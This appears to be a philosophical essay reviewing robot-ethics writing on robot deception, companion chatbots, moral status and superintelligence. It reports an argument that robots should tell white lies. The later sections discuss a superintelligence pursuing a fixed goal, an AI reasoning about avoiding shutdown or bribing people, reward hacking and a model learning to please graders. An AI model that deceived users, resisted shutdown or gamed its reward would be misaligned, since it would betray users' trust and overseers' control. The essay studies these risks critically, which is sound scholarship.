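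Participants watched a hexbug for a while and then had to smash it. Some first heard a story about it. In Science Friday's *How Strong Is The Human-Robot Bond?*, Darling gives the example of a robot called Frank, whose favourite colour is red and who likes to play. People who heard a story often hesitated longer before striking. The researchers also gave participants a psychological empathy test. Darling told Lalji that the story had a huge effect on highly empathic people, while people with low empathy "didn't care either way".

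People can hesitate before hitting something for many reasons, including surprise at the request or a suspicion that the experimenter is fond of Frank. Because the hesitation was linked to empathy, sympathy is the most likely explanation for at least part of it, but this doesn't show that anyone believed Frank could suffer.

In *'Who's Johnny?'*, her chapter for the book, Darling (2015) concludes that anthropomorphic framing is desirable for some robots and undesirable for others, and that designers could use framing to distinguish between them. Hospitals have examples of both. Landymore, in *Hospitals Deploying Robot Programmed to Act Like Child to Comfort Pediatric Patients*, describes Robin, a cartoon face on a rolling torso that jokes with patients in the voice of a seven-year-old girl. A personality helps if Robin's job is to cheer up a frightened child. It suits a child's exoskeleton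 less well, since human-like features, Borenstein and colleagues warn, encourage people to expect a robot to promote the child's welfare. On Darling's view, a hospital could reasonably give Robin a life story and the exoskeleton only a model number.

### The case for robots that lie

In "White Lies and Silver Tongues", Will Bridewell and Alistair Isaac argue that robots will need to be able to deceive people to work well with them.

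Danaher describes their account of deception in *Robot Betrayal*. Every conversation has standing norms, or shared expectations, such as being truthful or polite, and a speaker deceives when she breaks them to serve an ulterior motive. If a friend asks what you thought of his poem and you reply that he must have put a lot of work into it, you have avoided the question but stayed within the normal rules of conversation. Someone can also deceive without saying anything false, for example by distracting the listener with an irrelevant truth, which philosophers call paltering.

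To deceive, a robot would need a theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people believe and want. It would also need to represent ulterior motives and the standing norms that those motives override. Bridewell told Gizmodo that a robot needs the same abilities to detect deception. Suppose a car dealer says that high mileage proves a car will last. To recognise this as a lie, the robot must represent both the truth about the car and what the dealer believes about it. If the dealer believes the claim, she is mistaken rather than lying, and knowing her motives helps the robot judge which is more likely.

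This is a good argument for giving robots the ability to understand deception, but it doesn't show that they should practise it. To show that, Isaac uses an old philosophical example in which a murderer demands to know where his intended victim is. A robot that cannot lie can at best stay silent, when a lie could send the murderer the wrong way. Isaac notes that the first of Asimov's fictional laws of robotics may therefore require a robot to lie, because it forbids letting a human come to harm through inaction.

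Most people would agree that a robot should lie to the murderer. But a robot that lies in emergencies must recognise them, and will sometimes mistake an anxious relative for a killer. The example also does little to justify everyday white lies, which Isaac and Bridewell defend mainly because they help people get along. Isaac hopes that robots that compliment our hair will come to seem more like us, and thinks this would help teamwork. Borenstein and colleagues would see a danger in this, because seeming human is one of the things that lead people to overtrust a robot.

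Bridewell's example from the workplace has a similar problem. Under the "Scotty Principle", named after the engineer in *Star Trek*, a worker triples her estimate of how long a job will take. This makes her look efficient and protects her supervisor's plans from delays. It works only while the supervisor doesn't know about it, and if every robot in a factory did it, he would soon learn to divide their estimates by three.

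Anthropic takes the opposite position on white lies. The constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 rules out even those that many people consider harmless, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. Claude may still decline to share information, choose what to emphasise and phrase it kindly, so it could give Isaac and Bridewell's answer about the poem only if this didn't leave the poet with a false impression. One of Anthropic's reasons is that Claude talks to many people, so a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. This seems right for a system with millions of users, because if they learn that it flatters people, none of them can take its praise seriously.

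### Which deceptions are wrong?

Danaher thinks the debate has mixed up three kinds of deception. A robot can mislead people about the outside world, which he calls external state deception. It can suggest that it has an ability or feeling it lacks (superficial state deception). Or it can conceal an ability it has (hidden state deception), as when a robot turns its eyes away while a hidden camera keeps recording.

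Danaher thinks lies about the outside world should follow the same moral rules for robots as for people. More controversially, he claims that superficial state deception usually isn't deception. We can't look inside other people's minds, so their behaviour is the best evidence of what they feel. He argues that, for ethical purposes, we should judge robots by the same evidence. If a robot's behaviour is consistently and completely affectionate, its user is entitled to treat the affection as real. He treats whether a machine could have feelings as a separate question and takes no position on it here.

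Hidden state deception worries Danaher most, and he describes it as a form of betrayal. This assumes that people trust robots in the personal sense, since we don't normally speak of an appliance betraying its owner. But the betrayer will often be a company. Danaher recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and compares the robot to Christian in the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, who woos Roxane with words another man wrote.

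An exoskeleton that fails on purpose to keep a child alert would also be hiding an ability, but for the child's own good. Danaher's view allows this because he accepts that a good enough ulterior motive may justify even hidden state deception. The designers could avoid most of the problem by telling the parents in advance that some failures will be deliberate.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, focus on the person who is deceived and argue that deception doesn't require intent. A viceroy butterfly deceives birds because it looks like the inedible monarch. Some people with dementia believe that a toy doll is a real baby and give up their bed for it, though the toymaker didn't intend this. So a robot that makes people think it loves them deceives them, even if its designers didn't mean it to. The Sharkeys don't object to every such illusion.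 They accept that a robotic seal can comfort a patient, and hold that deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society.

The Sharkeys have the stronger argument, at least for the users they care about most. Danaher admits that painted eyes can fool people and says we should look at more of the robot's behaviour before deciding that it can see. A toddler or a person with dementia often can't do that. The Sharkeys would ban robots for such users until manufacturers prove that the robots do no psychological harm, much as drug companies must test a medicine.

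*Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) offers a way to divide the responsibility by separating the human qualities that users see in a robot from those that developers design into it. Developers are clearly responsible for the qualities they design, while users may bear more responsibility for impressions peculiar to them. Even then, Axelsson and Shevlin think developers may be responsible if the user is a child or has a cognitive impairment.

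In 2024, Andres Rosero and colleagues published a survey of how people judge Danaher's three kinds of deception. Each of the 498 participants read one scenario and answered questions about it (Brewer Gillham, 2024, *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*).

| Kind of deception | Scenario | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| External state | A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her late husband will be home soon | Most approval; people said it spared her pain |
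| Superficial state | A shop robot falsely complains of pain while moving furniture, and a person asks someone else to take over | More disapproval; about half said nothing could justify it |
| Hidden state | A cleaning robot films a visitor without her knowledge | Most disapproval; most said nothing could justify it |

The result for the cleaning robot fits Danaher's ranking. The result for the shop robot fits less well, because participants thought it moderately deceptive and he would usually deny that such behaviour is deception. But the scenarios also differ in who benefits. The care robot lies to comfort someone, while the shop robot's complaint leaves a person with the heavy lifting, so we can't tell whether people object to a robot faking pain or to a robot avoiding work. A fairer test would include a robot that fakes pain for a patient's benefit and one that lies about the outside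 world to sell the patient something.

### Care, friendship and love

Darian Meacham and Matthew Studley's chapter considers whether a care robot could ever truly care for patients, according to Maastricht University. Its subtitle, "It's All in the Movement", suggests that the answer lies in what the robot does. This is partly right, since a nurse who is thinking about her holiday can still care for a patient well. But patients often also want to matter to somebody, and skilful movement alone may not give them that.

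Alexis Elder asks whether robot friends for autistic children are "Monopoly money or counterfeit currency". Aristotle compared people who pretend to be friends with people who forge coins. Monopoly money is also fake, but it harms nobody because the players know what it is. Some robots are clearly meant as practice. KASPAR, for example, is a robot the size of a young child, and its designers gave it facial expressions and gestures to encourage autistic children to interact with other people. If it succeeds, the child ends up with more human company. The danger is that a child takes the robot for a real friend and stops looking for others. Children who find social signals hard to read may be especially likely to make that mistake.

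Two chapters in the next part of the book are about love. Adrian Cheok and colleagues write about "lovotics", the attempt to engineer love between people and robots. Piotr Boltuc imagines a robot lover that does everything a human lover does but has no inner experience. For Danaher, the robot's perfect behaviour would entitle its partner to treat its love as genuine. Boltuc thinks it still makes sense to care whether the robot feels anything. Many people would agree with him, since a woman who learned that her husband had never felt anything for her would find little comfort in the fact that he had always acted as if he did.

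### Companions without bodies

The machines that people now confide in are mostly chatbots, which have no body. In 2025, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI published a four-week randomised trial with 981 participants. They assigned people to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voice styles, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and emotional dependence, but this advantage faded with heavy use. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day tended to be lonelier, depend on it more and socialise less with others.

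That last finding doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot but not the hours people spent with it. Loneliness may also have led to heavy use. The study tested ChatGPT, which is a general assistant, and an app that presents itself as a girlfriend could have quite different effects.

California has regulated companion chatbots without waiting for better evidence. Its law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human, and must have a protocol for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default tell them at least every three hours that it isn't human and remind them to take a break.

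In the first *Robot Ethics* volume, the roboticist Matthias Scheutz had similarly proposed that the law require robots to remind users continuously that they are machines without emotions. Sharkey and Sharkey doubted that this would stop people from becoming attached. Darling's findings support their doubt, because her participants knew that Frank was a toy and many still hesitated. Reminders can correct a false belief, but a lonely teenager may already know that the chatbot isn't human and still prefer its company.

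## Can a machine be a moral agent, have moral status, or become good by being intelligent?

Someone who prefers a chatbot's company may still wonder whether it could wrong her, which would require it to be a moral agent, or whether she could wrong it, which would require it to have moral status.

### Judging robots and judging their makers

In "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing", Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves deny that robots are moral agents. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's summary, they conclude that robot ethics ought to be consequentialist, which means judging what robots do only by the results. But they argue that people may still do wrong by creating such robots.

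These claims are compatible, though they seem to conflict. It can be best for a robot to kill one person to save five, yet wrong to build a robot that will, because a ban on killing the innocent applies only to agents. A rockslide can't break that rule, so we can only say that a rockslide that kills one hiker is less bad than one that kills five. The same is true of robots if they aren't agents. But an engineer is an agent, and if she starts a small rockslide that kills one hiker in order to stop a bigger one from burying five, many people would say she has wronged him. They could say the same if she programs a robot to kill one person to save five.

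This makes the two claims consistent, but it gives the engineer little guidance about what she may build. Talbot and colleagues offer an argument that would give her more freedom, which Francis and Karhu (2023) report and criticise in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*. Perhaps it is wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death on someone for a 0.01% chance of curing them all. Programming a car is more like imposing the small risk, since a car will very rarely have to choose between respecting someone's rights and doing the most good.

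Francis and Karhu reply that a company may sell 100,000 cars. If each has a 0.01% chance of facing such a choice, the chance that none of them does is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.0045%. The company can be almost certain that its rule will be used on somebody, so a large manufacturer can't rely on the argument.

Francis and Karhu have a better argument for the same freedom. Three unconscious patients have a disease that will soon take one of three equally likely forms. Each form spares a different patient and kills the other two. A drug would kill the patient who would have lived and save the other two. If a doctor waits until she knows the form, giving the drug means killing one healthy person to save two. But programming a medical robot beforehand to give the drug cuts every patient's risk of death from two-thirds to one-third, so all three have reason to want it. The argument works only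 while nobody knows whom the drug will kill. It applies less well to self-driving cars, because someone who walks everywhere knows she will never be the passenger.

An engineer who has settled on principles must still get a machine to apply them. Michał Klincewicz's chapter, *Challenges to engineering moral reasoners* (2017), is about two obstacles to this, time and context. Computer scientists have run into both. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, argue that ethical reasoning often has to work in real time. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 28 metres if its computer takes two seconds to answer a moral question. Context matters because a care robot that rightly refuses to tell a neighbour what medication a patient takes should tell a paramedic. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*,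 propose feeding contextual information into the ethical reasoner in logical form. But something must first work out which facts are relevant, and this takes longer the more facts it considers.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (2016), Klincewicz had already proposed a moral reasoning engine that presents people with Kantian or utilitarian arguments and lets them decide whether they are persuaded. Such a machine would largely avoid these problems, because people can usually take their time over an argument and they know their own situation.

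### Tests for moral status

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, note the common worry that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that human moral decisions depend on. But a robot with a mind rich enough to remove that worry might have moral standing, and it would then be doubtful whether we may create it to serve us. Steve Petersen's chapter in the 2012 volume, *Designing People to Serve*, raised a similar question. It imagines a "Person-o-Matic" that makes people out of metal or flesh, with whatever appetites its operator selects, and asks which buttons the operator may press.

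To know when such questions arise, we need a way to tell which machines have moral status. Michael LaBossiere, in *Testing the Moral Status of Artificial Beings* (2017), suggests matching artificial beings with existing ones, such as humans and animals, and giving them the corresponding status. Some tests for a match would draw on theories that base status on reason, like Kant's, and others on theories that base it on feeling, like Mill's. Because any test leaves room for doubt, LaBossiere argues for a presumption of status, like the presumption of innocence in law.

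The comparison with the legal presumption of innocence is limited because nobody doubts that a defendant is a person, whereas LaBossiere's presumption would have to cover beings whose moral status is in question. It would cover even thermostats unless a machine first had to show some sign of reason or feeling, and then most of the argument would be about what counts as a sign.

Conversation has become a much weaker sign of feeling since LaBossiere wrote. Language models are trained on text in which people describe pain, love and fear, so they can describe these feelings convincingly whether or not they feel anything. In the Turing test experiments, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human twice as often when it was instructed to play a character. It would be strange if a few lines of instructions could give a machine moral status. This doesn't show that language models feel nothing, but it makes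 their reports of feelings poor evidence either way.

Tests of reason are more reliable, because a machine that argues soundly about an unfamiliar case is doing at least part of what reasoning involves. A Kantian may therefore have to take language models seriously before a follower of Mill does, although Kant also expected a rational being to act on its reasons.

Other tests have the same difficulty. Shevlin's *How Could We Know When a Robot was a Moral Patient?* (2021) considers five kinds of evidence, which are our intuitions, intelligence, desires and autonomous behaviour, sentience, and behaviour equivalent to that of beings we already count as moral patients. In animals these tend to go together, but a language model can show impressive intelligence with little evidence that it is sentient. Sparrow proposed a "Turing Triage Test", in which a hospital can save either a patient or an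 intelligent machine, and the machine passes if the choice is the same kind of dilemma as one between two people. The test partly measures the people choosing, and Darling's volunteers hesitated even over a toy with a name.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* starts from the principle that if two beings deserve different moral consideration, there must be some relevant difference between them. That seems right, but most people would say the relevant difference is whether a machine feels anything, and we can't yet check that.

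Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* (2025), a commentary prompted partly by Anthropic's hiring of an AI welfare researcher, concludes that it is premature to devote important resources to the subject when AI is already causing harm through bias and disinformation. This argument about priorities is reasonable against a large programme but weaker against a small one, since we will need better tests for moral status before we have to act on their results, and nobody can say when we will have to act.

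Even a machine that passed every test might be hard to treat as a person. James DiGiovanna uses the term "para-persons" for beings that are self-aware, have intentions and can want to have different desires, but can also change their memories, preferences and character instantly. Suppose one of them commits a fraud, then deletes its memory of the crime and its greed. It is unclear whom we would be punishing, or why anyone should befriend something that might soon have a different character. DiGiovanna proposes asking which parts of a self bear responsibility and whether those parts have survived, and he recommends the same approach for ordinary people who change drastically. Alonso (2023) notes in *Can Robots have Personal Identity?* that philosophers have paid less attention to this problem than to robots' moral status.

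### Petersen's case for a good superintelligence

DiGiovanna thinks the changeable identity of machines threatens responsibility, while Petersen thinks it could help make them good. Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the manuscript of his chapter for the second volume, responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warns that a machine vastly more intelligent than people might destroy them in pursuit of a goal as trivial as making paperclips.

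The warning relies on the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake, could in principle go together with almost any degree of intelligence. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any end. Petersen's argument could succeed even if the thesis is true, because the thesis is about which combinations are possible and Petersen's argument is about which are likely.

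Petersen starts with a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine needs a way to decide whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is only 20 nanometres long, if it would snap when used, or if there is no paper left to clip. No programmer could write down all the answers in advance. The answers also matter to us, because a machine that has to make *useful* paperclips is much less of a threat. Petersen concludes that if programmers can't specify a complex final goal, the machine will have to learn it.

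A machine can learn that a means doesn't work. If it tries mining to get metal and finds none, it can try something else. It is harder to see how it could learn that its final goal was mistaken. If the goal fails some deeper standard, then meeting that standard was the real final goal. If there is no deeper standard, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma, after David Hume's view that beliefs can't change our goals without some other goal in the background.

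Yet people do seem to learn what they want. When Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, we think he has found a better goal. Even if he always wanted happiness and has only found a better means to it, happiness is so vague that choosing the means is hardly different from working out the goal. Petersen proposes that coherence guides this process. A reasoner looks for the beliefs and goals that fit together best, and treats all of them as open to revision. If its goal both requires and forbids tiny paperclips, it has to revise something. Coherence is substantial enough to guide learning, he thinks, but too formal to be a final goal itself, so it escapes the dilemma.

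Petersen finds the same kind of reasoning in a design that Bostrom discusses. The machine considers every possible way of scoring outcomes, estimates how likely each is to be the right one, and acts on the weighted average. A car programmer would make a similar calculation across moral theories, and both calculations have the same problem with units. Petersen also admits that nobody knows how to specify what would make a way of scoring "right".

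### From Tuesdays to everyone

Coherence must also hold over time. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner, and therefore intelligent in the sense that matters.

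Petersen answers with Sharon Street's version of the case. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plot. This looks like bad planning even by Bostrom's standards. Hortense's goals seem to change twice a week, and he expects intelligent agents to protect their final goals from change because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still has it.

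The case of Hortense doesn't give Petersen's argument enough support, because she gets into trouble by switching goals, and a machine that wanted paperclips every day would not have that problem. Petersen concludes from the case that a coherent plan requires cooperation with one's future selves. He then asks who those selves are when the planner is software that can copy itself and swap memories. Bostrom suggests that it may be better to tell such agents apart by their goals than by their bodies or memories. He calls a group of them that shares a goal a "teleological thread". A machine on such a thread would see no important difference between finishing a job itself and leaving it to a descendant.

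Petersen himself adds that the thread also runs backwards. The machine's designers aimed it at a goal, just as it aims its successors, so learning what they wanted is part of learning what its goal is. It would work out that people want paperclips to hold paper. If the designer was a mad scientist taking revenge on her old boss at an office supply store, the machine would see that she too is on a thread with other people. It would end up looking for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

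The backward step is the weakest. A machine has an obvious reason to care whether its successors share its goal, because they can help achieve it, but it has no such reason to care what its predecessors wanted. A woman may know that her parents raised her to be a doctor and still become a painter. Petersen could reply that she already has goals of her own, while the machine is still working out what its goal is and needs evidence. But the designers' wishes are evidence only if the machine is trying to find out what they meant, and getting it to try is much of what they would have to achieve in the first place.

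Counting everyone's goals also creates a problem if copies of software are separate beings with goals, because a machine could make a trillion copies that want paperclips. Petersen doesn't say that coherence works like a vote, but he would need to explain why the copies' goals shouldn't outweigh ours.

Allan Gibbard's coherent Caligula, a consistent agent who wants as much suffering as possible, raises a different worry. Petersen accepts that such an agent seems possible, which is why he relies on beliefs about identity as well as coherence. But those beliefs might not help, because if Caligula learned that there is no sharp line between himself and others, he could conclude that his own suffering would be welcome too. His goal is already settled, so he doesn't need to consider anyone else's goals.

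### Simple goals and long odds

Petersen admits that his argument doesn't cover superintelligences with goals too simple to need learning. For example, a programmer might describe one exact paperclip, down to its alloy and shape, and tell the machine to make as many as possible. Petersen is inclined to think a goal this simple couldn't support real intelligence. If it could, he writes, "we would still be in serious trouble". Bostrom claimed in 2012 that simple goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than human values.

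Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30%. He goes no higher because each claim in the argument may be plausible while all of them together are much less so. The argument has about seven steps: five that Petersen credits to Bostrom, his own about predecessors, and the claim that coherence among everyone's goals is ethics. If the steps were independent and each had a probability of 0.84, the probability of all seven would be 0.84^7, or about 0.30. At 0.9 each it would be 0.48, and at 0.75 it would be 0.13.

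These numbers are an illustration, not how Petersen reached his estimate. The steps probably aren't independent, since someone who accepts that machines learn goals by seeking coherence will find the later steps easier to accept. Still, small changes in confidence make a large difference to the result, so the 30% is best read as a rough statement of Petersen's confidence in the argument. He thinks even this chance should affect how much money goes to AI safety instead of causes like famine relief. His estimate also leaves a 70% chance that intelligence alone won't make a machine good, and he agrees with Bostrom that we should proceed very carefully.

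### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raise a different objection to Bostrom's warning in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They argue that the warning relies on two senses of "intelligence". To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, but the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal. They imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. In the usual story, it can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a machine that can think this far beyond the board could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

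In his reply, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung argues that a superintelligent machine might well conclude that an act is wrong and do it anyway. A machine could answer moral questions better than any philosopher and still have making paperclips as its only goal. Changing that goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so the machine would have no motive to change it. Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act right without being somewhat motivated to do it. If so, Dung says, a machine that calls killing wrong and then kills everyone hasn't made a sincere moral judgement, but that wouldn't make anyone safer.

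Dung has the stronger argument, but he assumes that the machine has a settled final goal, while Petersen is writing about a machine that is still finding out what its goal is. Which of them is right therefore depends on how machines actually get their goals.

Dung cites reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Designers can train systems to be very good at maximising almost any reward, even one as simple as a video game score. Some game-playing programs move endlessly in circles because this earns points, although their designers wanted them to play the game. If the reward fixes the system's final goal, then goals that need no learning are already common, and Petersen's gap is large. Petersen suggests that several reward signals might be harder to cheat than one, and that balancing them would itself be a form of coherence reasoning.

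Dung leaves open how far this reasoning applies. Perhaps only some rewards can train the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would need, in which case great ability would put some limits on a machine's goals. It is also harder to say what counts as a final goal in a system trained in other ways. Commercial language models are a mixed case, because developers first train them on text and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback.

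Feedback of this kind can reward something other than what the designers want. Suppose they want honest answers, but the people grading the machine can only reward answers that look honest to them. The machine might acquire the goal of being honest, or the goal of pleasing its graders. Pleasing graders is an abstract aim that can cover very different tasks, so a machine that learned it would have a complex goal, much as Petersen expects. But it could know exactly what its designers wanted and still try to please the graders instead. Petersen would then need to explain why reflection should override what training had rewarded.
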